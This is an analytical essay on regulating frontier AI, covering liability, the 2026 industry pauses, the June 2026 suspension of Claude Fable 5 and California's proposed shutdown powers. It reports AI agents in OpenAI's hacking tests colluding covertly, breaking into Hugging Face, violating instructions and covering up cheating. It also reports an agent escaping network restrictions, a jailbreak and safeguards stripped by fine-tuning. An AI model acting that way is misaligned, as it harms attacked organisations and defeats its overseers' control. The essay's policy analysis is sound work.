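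Nuclear power faced the same difficulty. A 1957 law requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together now provide roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that amount. The scheme pays victims of ordinary accidents promptly, but it leaves compensation for the worst accidents largely to the government.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. Because no court will award damages after the worst disasters, he suggested that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such accidents were 100 times as common as a $1 trillion catastrophe, adding $10 billion to each award would make the developer's expected damages roughly equal the catastrophe's expected harm. A small firm could not pay that either, so he would combine the rule with compulsory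 insurance. Courts would still have to estimate how likely each accident was to become a disaster, a probability that experts already dispute.

### Who notices, and who can still act

Competitors can see a high price, and customers notice many faulty products and complain. Harm from an AI system's own conduct can be harder to detect, even for its developer.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had been messaging each other when they should have had no contact, and that about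 700 of them took part in the attack. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its own models, in badly configured tests dating back to April.

Sceptics and worriers agree about much of this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated covertly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware. Whether the agents were self-aware or acted of their own volition matters less for correcting a failure than the fact that OpenAI took a week to trace the attack.

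Arbel and colleagues describe a smaller failure of the same kind, from an early OpenAI experiment. A programming mistake reversed the training signal, so the model learned to produce the text that human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. Nobody was hurt, and the researchers could run the experiment again. Arbel and colleagues think such an accident should count as a major one, because a similar mistake in a more capable system might be impossible to fix.

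Market correction also requires that the people who would end the harm survive it and remain free to act. In all the known cases of 2026 they did. OpenAI could shut its agents down, and Hugging Face could report what had happened. The L.A. Times argues that the systems were still under human control, and that their handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) blames flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can fix with known methods, such as closed test environments and continuous monitoring. If that is right, ordinary security work can reduce most of the danger from present systems. These cases are weaker evidence about later systems, because a developer that overlooks misconduct by a system it can switch off might also overlook it in one that it cannot.

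### Copies that nobody can call back

AI products are often easier to fix than monopolised markets. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can repair it for every user in an afternoon, or withdraw it.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anybody can copy them, and neither the developer nor a government can retrieve every copy. Arbel and colleagues note that Llama 2, a model released by Meta, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on many smartphones and takes a little over an hour to download at home. If a government recovered 99% of 100,000 copies, 1,000 would remain, and one might be enough for an attacker.

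Safeguards inside the model may not survive publication either. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which MIT researchers asked a Meta model for help obtaining a dangerous virus, and its safeguards blocked the request. About $200 worth of further training removed the safeguards, and the model then gave advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on the original training. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making and using a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence of how long safeguards last than of how many people could carry out an attack.

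Stout sees a benefit in copying, because defenders can keep the tools too. Releasing a model's weights is therefore a bet that defenders will gain more than attackers. Nobody can undo a release, so option value naturally applies. A developer that first offers a model only on its own computers can publish the weights later.

### What the companies did in 2026

The best evidence that something would correct a failure to stop dangerous AI is that companies corrected themselves. One government suspended a model in June 2026, but most of the year's pauses were voluntary. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run had also stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking tests and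 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September. It promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its testers' limits in internal tests.

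These decisions must have been expensive, and the companies made them before anyone died. They are hard to explain if developers respond only to profit. They also fit the view that reputation, customers and fear of lawsuits can restrain a firm, at least when an incident becomes public.

But the corrections were incomplete. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the first pause had not closed every route out of a test environment. On 1 September OpenAI had classified an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own safety rules as its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions. That may have been reasonable, but the same company measured the danger, decided what restrictions were enough and stood to earn the revenue.

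Companies' motives are also hard to judge. GZERO Media points out that AI companies preparing to sell shares benefit from making their products sound powerful, and that a slower pace suits firms struggling to pay for data centres. A pause made to save money does as much good as a principled one, but it is less reliable because the company may not pause again when doing so becomes costly.

AI companies' written safety commitments can depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without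 comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Both clauses have a rational basis. Suppose a pause costs a developer $1 billion if its main rival also pauses, and $10 billion if the rival carries on and takes its customers. Suppose also that carrying on without proper safeguards has an expected loss of $3 billion. The developer will then do whatever its rival does. Two such firms could both be careful or both be careless, and either outcome would last because neither firm would gain by changing course alone. So each developer's restraint depends on the least careful competitor it takes seriously.

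An agreement among developers would solve this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their work, and GZERO Media reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. But an agreement among competitors to hold back new products looks much like the bare restraint that Easterbrook wanted courts to condemn without further inquiry, so companies might need a government's permission to make one.

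### The case for restraint

Thierer (2022) argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that people learn how a technology fails, and how to fix it, mostly by using it. On this view, rules written in advance will forbid harmless things and miss problems nobody anticipated, so requiring prior permission adds false positives without reliably reducing false negatives. He prefers remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

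The 2026 incidents partly support him, because companies learned from failures that did limited harm. Whether that continues depends on small failures coming before a catastrophe. If small failures are 50 times as common as catastrophes, there is about a 2% chance that a catastrophe will come first. That is fairly reassuring, but if the catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is still $200 billion. The calculation fits escapes from test environments better than biological attacks, which may have no small version to learn from.

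Thierer makes an exception to his rule and accepts strict precaution where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, as with autonomous weapons. He would also limit nuclear and chemical technology. So he disagrees with advocates of earlier intervention about whether frontier models belong in the same category. He wants critics to prove that they do through cost-benefit analysis, but the clearest proof that a model could cause a catastrophe would come after it had caused one.

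The International Center for Law & Economics compares AI with photography. Legislators never created a general accountability system for cameras, but they punish people who use them to spy or plan burglaries. The Center also relies on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony was not liable for customers who illegally copied television programmes, because its video recorder had substantial lawful uses. An AI model has far more lawful uses than a video recorder, but the Court was weighing lost royalties. The number of lawful uses would matter much less if an unlawful use could kill a million people.

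The centre rejected fears of superintelligence as a basis for new rules because the systems of the time were "essentially just advanced prediction engines" and nowhere near general intelligence. It conceded that it might have to revisit this view as the technology progressed. Stout, writing in May 2026, accepts that some AI abilities could be dangerous and considers identity checks, like those at banks, for customers who want access to the most sensitive ones. He is wary of licensed outside verifiers because developers would pay them, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies.

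*No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Stout's identity checks are a good example. They cost far less than a halt and act on the few customers who might misuse a model. But they would do nothing about loss of control inside the developer's own laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began.

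### The case for acting before the harm

Arbel and colleagues argue that if nobody can be sure of AI's dangers, nobody can be sure of its benefits either, so uncertainty alone does not favour leaving it unregulated. They then apply the maximin rule that Sunstein had considered for catastrophes, and conclude that governments should review AI systems in advance, from training to release. Developers would need a licence to build a new system or to use one in a new setting, but Arbel and colleagues do not propose a ban.

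Their most useful argument for error-cost analysis is that later generations will still be able to speed up. A comment on the LessWrong post *bostrom goes unheard* argues more starkly that a society that is too cautious has a thousand years to correct itself, while one that loses control of AI never can. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, similarly argued in November 2026 that over-regulation does little harm by comparison and that a halt would not last for ever.

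This reverses Easterbrook's claim that wrongful interventions last longer than wrongful inactions. It also has a weakness that maximin obscures, which is that a world without advanced AI has its own worst outcomes. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* asks whether fear of AI-designed viruses should stop people from developing systems that might produce a vaccine against all viruses, including natural ones. Arbel and colleagues answer that a government could relax its rules in an emergency. They acknowledge the objection that there might not be enough time, but respond that this does not justify having no regulation. That is right, but it does not justify a long halt, because a government cannot make up for years of missing research after an epidemic has begun.

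### How long a wrongful halt would last

Defenders of restraint have some evidence that wrongful interventions persist. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. A halt order is easier to end than a regulation if it expires on a fixed date. The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. But officials could renew an order repeatedly, and the visible-victims argument suggests that they would find it hard to lift one if any risk remained.

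A halt can also do lasting damage, most clearly through lost benefits, since a late medicine does nothing for patients who have already died. Grace's argument is therefore about proportion, because a temporary halt does cause a permanent loss, but the length of the halt limits how large that loss is.

Intervention could also entrench the largest firms. The centre gives the example of a rule that costs each company $1 million a year to follow, which is 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers but $100 per customer for a newcomer with 10,000. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it applies less obviously to a halt on the most capable models, which would stop the leaders first and let smaller firms catch up. A badly designed halt could still protect the leaders, for instance by letting them keep selling their existing models while forbidding anyone else to build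 an equivalent.

The halt could also pass the lead to another country. President Trump gave this as his reason for rejecting Amodei's proposal, according to GZERO Media, because it might forfeit the American lead over China. If a foreign developer then built the same dangerous model, the country that halted would have paid for the halt without escaping the harm. The threshold formula can include this. If a halt prevents only a share s of the expected harm, then

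p* = C(FP) / (C(FP) + s × C(FN))

Suppose a wrongful halt costs $100 billion for each year it lasts, and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion.

| Length of the halt | Threshold if it prevents all the harm | Threshold if it prevents a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 9% |
| 5 years | 5% | 33% |
| 20 years | 17% | 67% |

A short halt that works is justified at a very low probability of harm, but a long halt that other countries ignore requires stronger evidence than an ordinary civil lawsuit does. Grace's position is strong in the first case and weak in the second. Advocates of restraint tend to assume a long halt, while advocates of intervention tend to assume one that works, so they can disagree about policy even if they agree on the danger. The table also suggests that a government should try to secure other countries' cooperation before it orders a long halt, since cooperation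 can reduce how probable the harm must be to justify it more than any plausible argument about the cost can.

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch argues that safety and innovation need not conflict. He looks for measures with a small burden and a large effect, and names them after Pareto's rule of thumb that a few causes produce most of the results. His main example is requiring developers to record how they test and improve their systems. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, requires them to keep testing records and tell the authorities about potential risks.

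Herbosch also argues that refusing to act is not neutral. He cites a proposal in the US Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The proposal would have prevented states from adapting liability and discrimination law to AI, while leaving in place the practical obstacles facing people harmed by AI.

Error-cost analysis supports much of this. Better records help a regulator separate dangerous models from safe ones, which can reduce both kinds of error. They also help injured people and insurers, and with them OpenAI might have taken less than a week to identify its own agents. But Herbosch worked from discrimination and liability cases, in which a court can act after the harm. If a regulator estimated from the records a 5% chance that an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe, it would still have to choose between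 stopping the model and letting it go ahead.

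## The first government suspension of an AI model and the halt powers proposed after it, June to December 2026

In June 2026 the American government faced that choice over a model already on sale. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. The government intervened three days later, and by that night neither version was available to anyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, no government intervention had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model.

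### The order of 12 June

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security but gave no details of the danger. They used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

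The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, reported the results of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

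Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's concern more fully. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models could find the same flaws. All the models it tried, at least eight, could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because testers can find some narrow jailbreak in any model. It still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they use a transparent process set out in law.

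On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted all the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, handles the requests it blocks.

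Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, fast warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He presented the redeployment as an approval and did not concede a mistake.

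### What the suspension cost, and to whom

The dates are well established. Most of the rest is one company's account.

| Who lost | What they lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | The model, for about 19 days, though Anthropic's older models still worked | Public dates, and Willison's log |
| American Mythos 5 partners | A tool for finding security flaws, for at least 14 days | Anthropic's date for the first restoration |
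| Foreign Mythos 5 partners | The same tool, for longer | Anthropic was still seeking wider access on 30 June |
| Anthropic | Sales of a three-day-old model, and staff time | Its own statements, which give no dollar figure |
| Fable 5 users after the return | Harmless coding requests that the new classifier refuses | Anthropic admits it and users complained, with no rate given |

Anthropic also wrote of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier, so that figure may count everyone with access rather than everyone who used it. If 10 million people used it, and each valued it at $1 a day more than the older model they fell back on, the suspension cost them $190 million. If 300 million did, it cost $5.7 billion. The dollar a day is invented, and a programmer in the middle of a project may have lost far more.

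The benefit of preventing attacks is harder to estimate. Only attacks that someone would have carried out with Fable 5 during those 19 days, and could not have carried out with another tool, count toward it. Suppose such an attack would cost $10 billion, and take the lower figure for the cost of the halt. If the suspension would have prevented all the harm, ordering it was justified if the chance of an attack was above 1.9%. If an attacker could have done 95% as much damage with a model still on sale, the chance had to be above 28%. Anthropic's comparison with other models therefore matters more than its claim that the flaws were minor. If the comparison is right, suspending Fable 5 while leaving the others on sale prevented almost no harm, at least from the reported technique.

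The government could reply that it was concerned about what the jailbreak implied for Fable 5's safeguards, not the flaws themselves. Those safeguards restrict access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. A jailbreak three days after launch might mean that worse ones would follow. That worry is reasonable, but its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such an early jailbreak is if worse ones will follow than if they won't.

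Suppose officials had begun with a 10% chance that the safeguards had a serious hole, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak 90% of the time if there was one and 60% of the time if there was not. Amazon's finding would then raise the chance of a serious hole to only about 14%. If an attacker had a 2% chance of finding and using such a hole within 19 days, the probability of an attack would rise from 0.2% to 0.29%, still far below the 1.9% threshold. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.19%, and the suspension would have been worthwhile even before Amazon's report. On these numbers, the report should have changed the decision only if an attack would cost between about $66 billion and $95 billion.

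### Whether it was a false positive

Nobody used Fable 5 in an attack while it was suspended, but that would be true whether the model was harmless or the order prevented a disaster. A successful halt prevents the harm that would have shown it was justified. The FAA, by contrast, could compare its forecast for the 737 MAX with what happened while the aircraft kept flying.

Unlike a blocked drug, a suspended model can still be tested without exposing the public. The government and Anthropic spent over two weeks doing this. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not think the June version was weak, which is the best evidence that the order was a mistake. But this evidence comes from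 the company the order harmed, and officials may have known things they left out of the letter.

The months after Fable 5's return can't settle the matter either, because it went back on sale with a different classifier. If little harm followed, the model may never have been dangerous, or the repair may have worked. An investigator could learn more from the other models that wrote the same demonstration code and stayed on sale during the suspension. If criminals used them in the same way and did little damage, the reported technique was probably harmless in Fable 5 too. That would not show whether Fable 5's safeguards had a more serious weakness.

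Even if the model were proven harmless, the officials may not have decided badly, since a sound rule can still produce mostly needless halts, as in the first section's example. Their decision has to be judged by what they knew on 12 June and what it would have taken to learn more. By that standard the government looks worse, because Anthropic says it was given only verbal evidence, and checking whether older models could do the same thing might have taken a day.

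By the earlier figures, an extra day's delay had an expected loss of about $1.5 million, while a needless suspension cost $190 million. The check was worth making if it had even a 1% chance of changing the decision. For a $100 billion attack, the chance would have had to be 8%, which still seems a low threshold for a check that bore directly on whether the order would achieve anything.

### How the order's breadth set its cost

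The government was worried about a technique for getting past cybersecurity safeguards, but it responded by restricting access by nationality, which has little to do with that risk. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the rule would have made both kinds of error, because an American criminal could have kept Fable 5 while a foreign engineer defending a hospital's network would have lost it. Anthropic could not sort them, so the engineer's American colleagues lost it as well.

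The table uses the same invented figures (10 million users and a possible loss of $10 billion) and assumes that each measure would stop the attack.

| Measure, for 19 days | Share of use affected | Cost if the model is harmless | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model for everyone | 100% | $190 million | 1.9% |
| Bar foreign nationals only | 60% | $114 million | 1.1% |
| Bar software security work | 5% | $9.5 million | 0.095% |
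| Block the reported technique | 0.1% | $0.2 million | 0.002% |

An official who thought an attack had a one in 500 chance should have rejected the broad measures and accepted either of the narrow ones. But the narrow measures would fail if what Amazon had found was a sign of a wider weakness. It would have been sensible to block the technique at once, keep testing, and suspend the model if the tests found something worse. Anthropic needed time to train the new classifier and might have had to block far too many requests in the meantime, but that would still have been less harmful than blocking all of them.

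The order also had a higher cost because it took effect immediately. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check, though the week would also have helped an attacker. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls now. If they install them, the next order of this kind will be easier to obey. It will also be easier to issue, since a lower cost of error lowers the threshold for intervention. A ban on foreign users that doesn't inconvenience Americans might also last much longer than 19 days.

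Some of the damage from the order may outlast it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries whose access Washington cuts off have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or buy from a less restrictive supplier. If they do, a later American halt will prevent a smaller share of the harm, because more of the dangerous models will be out of its reach.

The new classifier also inconveniences users for as long as it runs. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and it widened that safety margin after the suspension. If the change sends an extra 2% of requests to the weaker model, the inconvenience will match that of the whole suspension after 950 days, or a little over two and a half years. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier, so the actual inconvenience may be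 much lower. Still, a short halt can leave behind a restriction that people don't count when they assess the halt.

### Review before release

A government that examined models before they went on sale could avoid interrupting anyone's work. The Trump administration had begun to build such a system on 2 June, ten days before the suspension, with an executive order on advanced AI. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

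In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and Conner asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Without knowing the standard, a developer may hold back a harmless model or spend money on tests that the reviewers don't care about, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers are missing dangerous models.

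Industry critics make a similar complaint about the suspension. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the lack of a set process for approving frontier models as the main lesson. *Fable's Return and Fallout* goes further and doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, because large firms might capture the process and only a few models would get through. This is a version of Easterbrook's fear about judges, applied to the reviewers of AI models.

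Review also makes wrongful intervention harder to see. Under a halt power, a harmless model stays on sale unless an official acts against it, and the people who lose it complain, as Fable 5's users did. Under a review system every model waits, and the people harmed by the delay are as hard to identify as the patients in Tabarrok's invisible graveyard. If reviewers hold 20 models a year for two weeks each, the delays total 280 days, almost 15 times the length of the Fable 5 suspension. A day's delay before launch does less harm than a day's interruption, since no one has come to depend on the model, and the government can run its tests while the developer runs its own. But the total delay is large enough that the government should have to show that its reviews catch problems.

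Review before release does not make a halt power unnecessary either. Anthropic says that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with it for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government still suspended the model over a jailbreak that became known only after release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 2 × 10^25 on improvements would exceed the limit. The rule is precise and has the same faults as the pilots' age limit, but counting fine-tuning prevents a developer from avoiding the definition by stopping just short of the limit and finishing the work afterwards.

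The bill also defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is present or impending. The definition doesn't specify a probability or a number of days, so officials using any emergency power based on it would have to decide how likely an impending catastrophe had to be. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote the state's main law on catastrophic AI risk and has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

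### California's proposal

California had already rejected one version of a halt power in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required large developers to build a "kill switch" and undergo outside audits, and several of the largest AI companies had fiercely opposed it. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no emergency mechanism and does not require a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in its own model to do anything about it.

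Newsom changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 18 September he asked state agencies to recommend new laws, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The Government Operations Agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on Anadolu Agency, describes the main features of the shutdown power. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

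| Feature | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk of losing control | False positives | False negatives, where harm is under way before it looks imminent |
| Developer acts first | False positives | False negatives, if the developer is slow or unaware |
| Order takes effect at once | False negatives | Costlier false positives |
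| Developer can ask a court to suspend the order | Long false positives | False negatives, if a judge lifts a justified order |
| Least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Costly false positives | False negatives, if the measure is too narrow |
| State lifts the order once the danger has passed | Long false positives | False negatives, if it lifts the order too soon |
| Investigation after every order | Both, in later cases | False negatives, if officials fear the review |

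The evidence rule could mean two very different things, and the legislature should specify which. If officials need compelling evidence that a catastrophe will happen, say a 75% probability, then by the threshold formula the state is treating a wrongful halt as three times as bad as failing to stop a catastrophe. That weighting makes no sense for an order lasting a few weeks. If they need compelling evidence that a catastrophe has a real chance of happening, say 2%, the rule works much better. Officials could then act on a small probability, but they would have to support it with good tests, not just a verbal account of a jailbreak.

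A single probability threshold for halting a model may not fit every case. California law counts an event as catastrophic from about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At the bottom of that range, a halt costing $190 million would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were at least 16%, while a near-zero chance would be enough to justify the same halt if the harm were a pandemic.

Of all the features of a halt power, developers have most reason to dislike orders that take effect before a hearing, but a comparison of expected losses supports such orders once it includes the harm a model might do while the hearing runs. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model has a 10% chance each day of leading to a $10 billion attack, and a halt costs $10 million a day. Waiting five days for a hearing carries an expected loss of about $205 million, compared with about $48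 million for halting the model first and holding the hearing during those five days. Halting first has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.2%. This result depends on the court deciding within days, because if the case took six months, a wrongful halt would cost about $1.8 billion, and the chance of danger would have to be much higher to justify halting first.

Letting the developer act first would probably have prevented the Fable 5 suspension, since Anthropic was willing to block the technique and did so. The same rule would have helped little with the Hugging Face attack, which was over before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The agency would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. That would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack either, because the deadline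 starts when the developer discovers the incident, but continuous outside monitoring might have.

The least restrictive measure is available only if somebody has prepared it, and the agency proposes preparations that would have mattered in June. Developers would have to plan with cloud companies how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that the plans work and that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Al Bayan reports that the agency accepts that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the power to halt it would be of little use after publication.

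The tests need some protection from the companies that pay for them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at METR, telling state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The agency suggests the state might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. It would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence. If these measures make the tests more accurate, they reduce both wrongful intervention and wrongful inaction.

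*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes a separate recommendation for a power to cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI without human input. An emergency order is simple to lift in principle, because officials can check whether a particular danger has passed, but a cap on a research method has no such end point. It could last for years, with the harm from a wrongful cap growing each year, and officials would have trouble showing that it was still needed or had ever been needed.

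The investigation after every order comes closest to solving the problem left by the Fable 5 case. It would work best if investigators tested the model as it was on the day of the order, before any repair, and compared it with other models then on sale. They should also record the probability of danger that officials had in mind when they acted. After enough orders, a state could check whether about 10% of the models its officials had thought 10% likely to be dangerous turned out dangerous. That would take decades at one or two orders a year, but even one honest comparison would give the public more information than it has about the June suspension.

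### The position in early December 2026

None of this was law. The recommendations needed the legislature's approval, and California had no power to shut down a model. In late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that if it didn't pass by then, he expected his successor to get it done "five, six months later". Meanwhile, the state was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which is the remedy Thierer would prefer.

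On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills. Newsom did not name the lawmakers, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

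A special session would let the laws take effect immediately, but the calendar made one unlikely in December. According to the legislative analyst Chris Micheli in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December to organise itself, then adjourn until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office.
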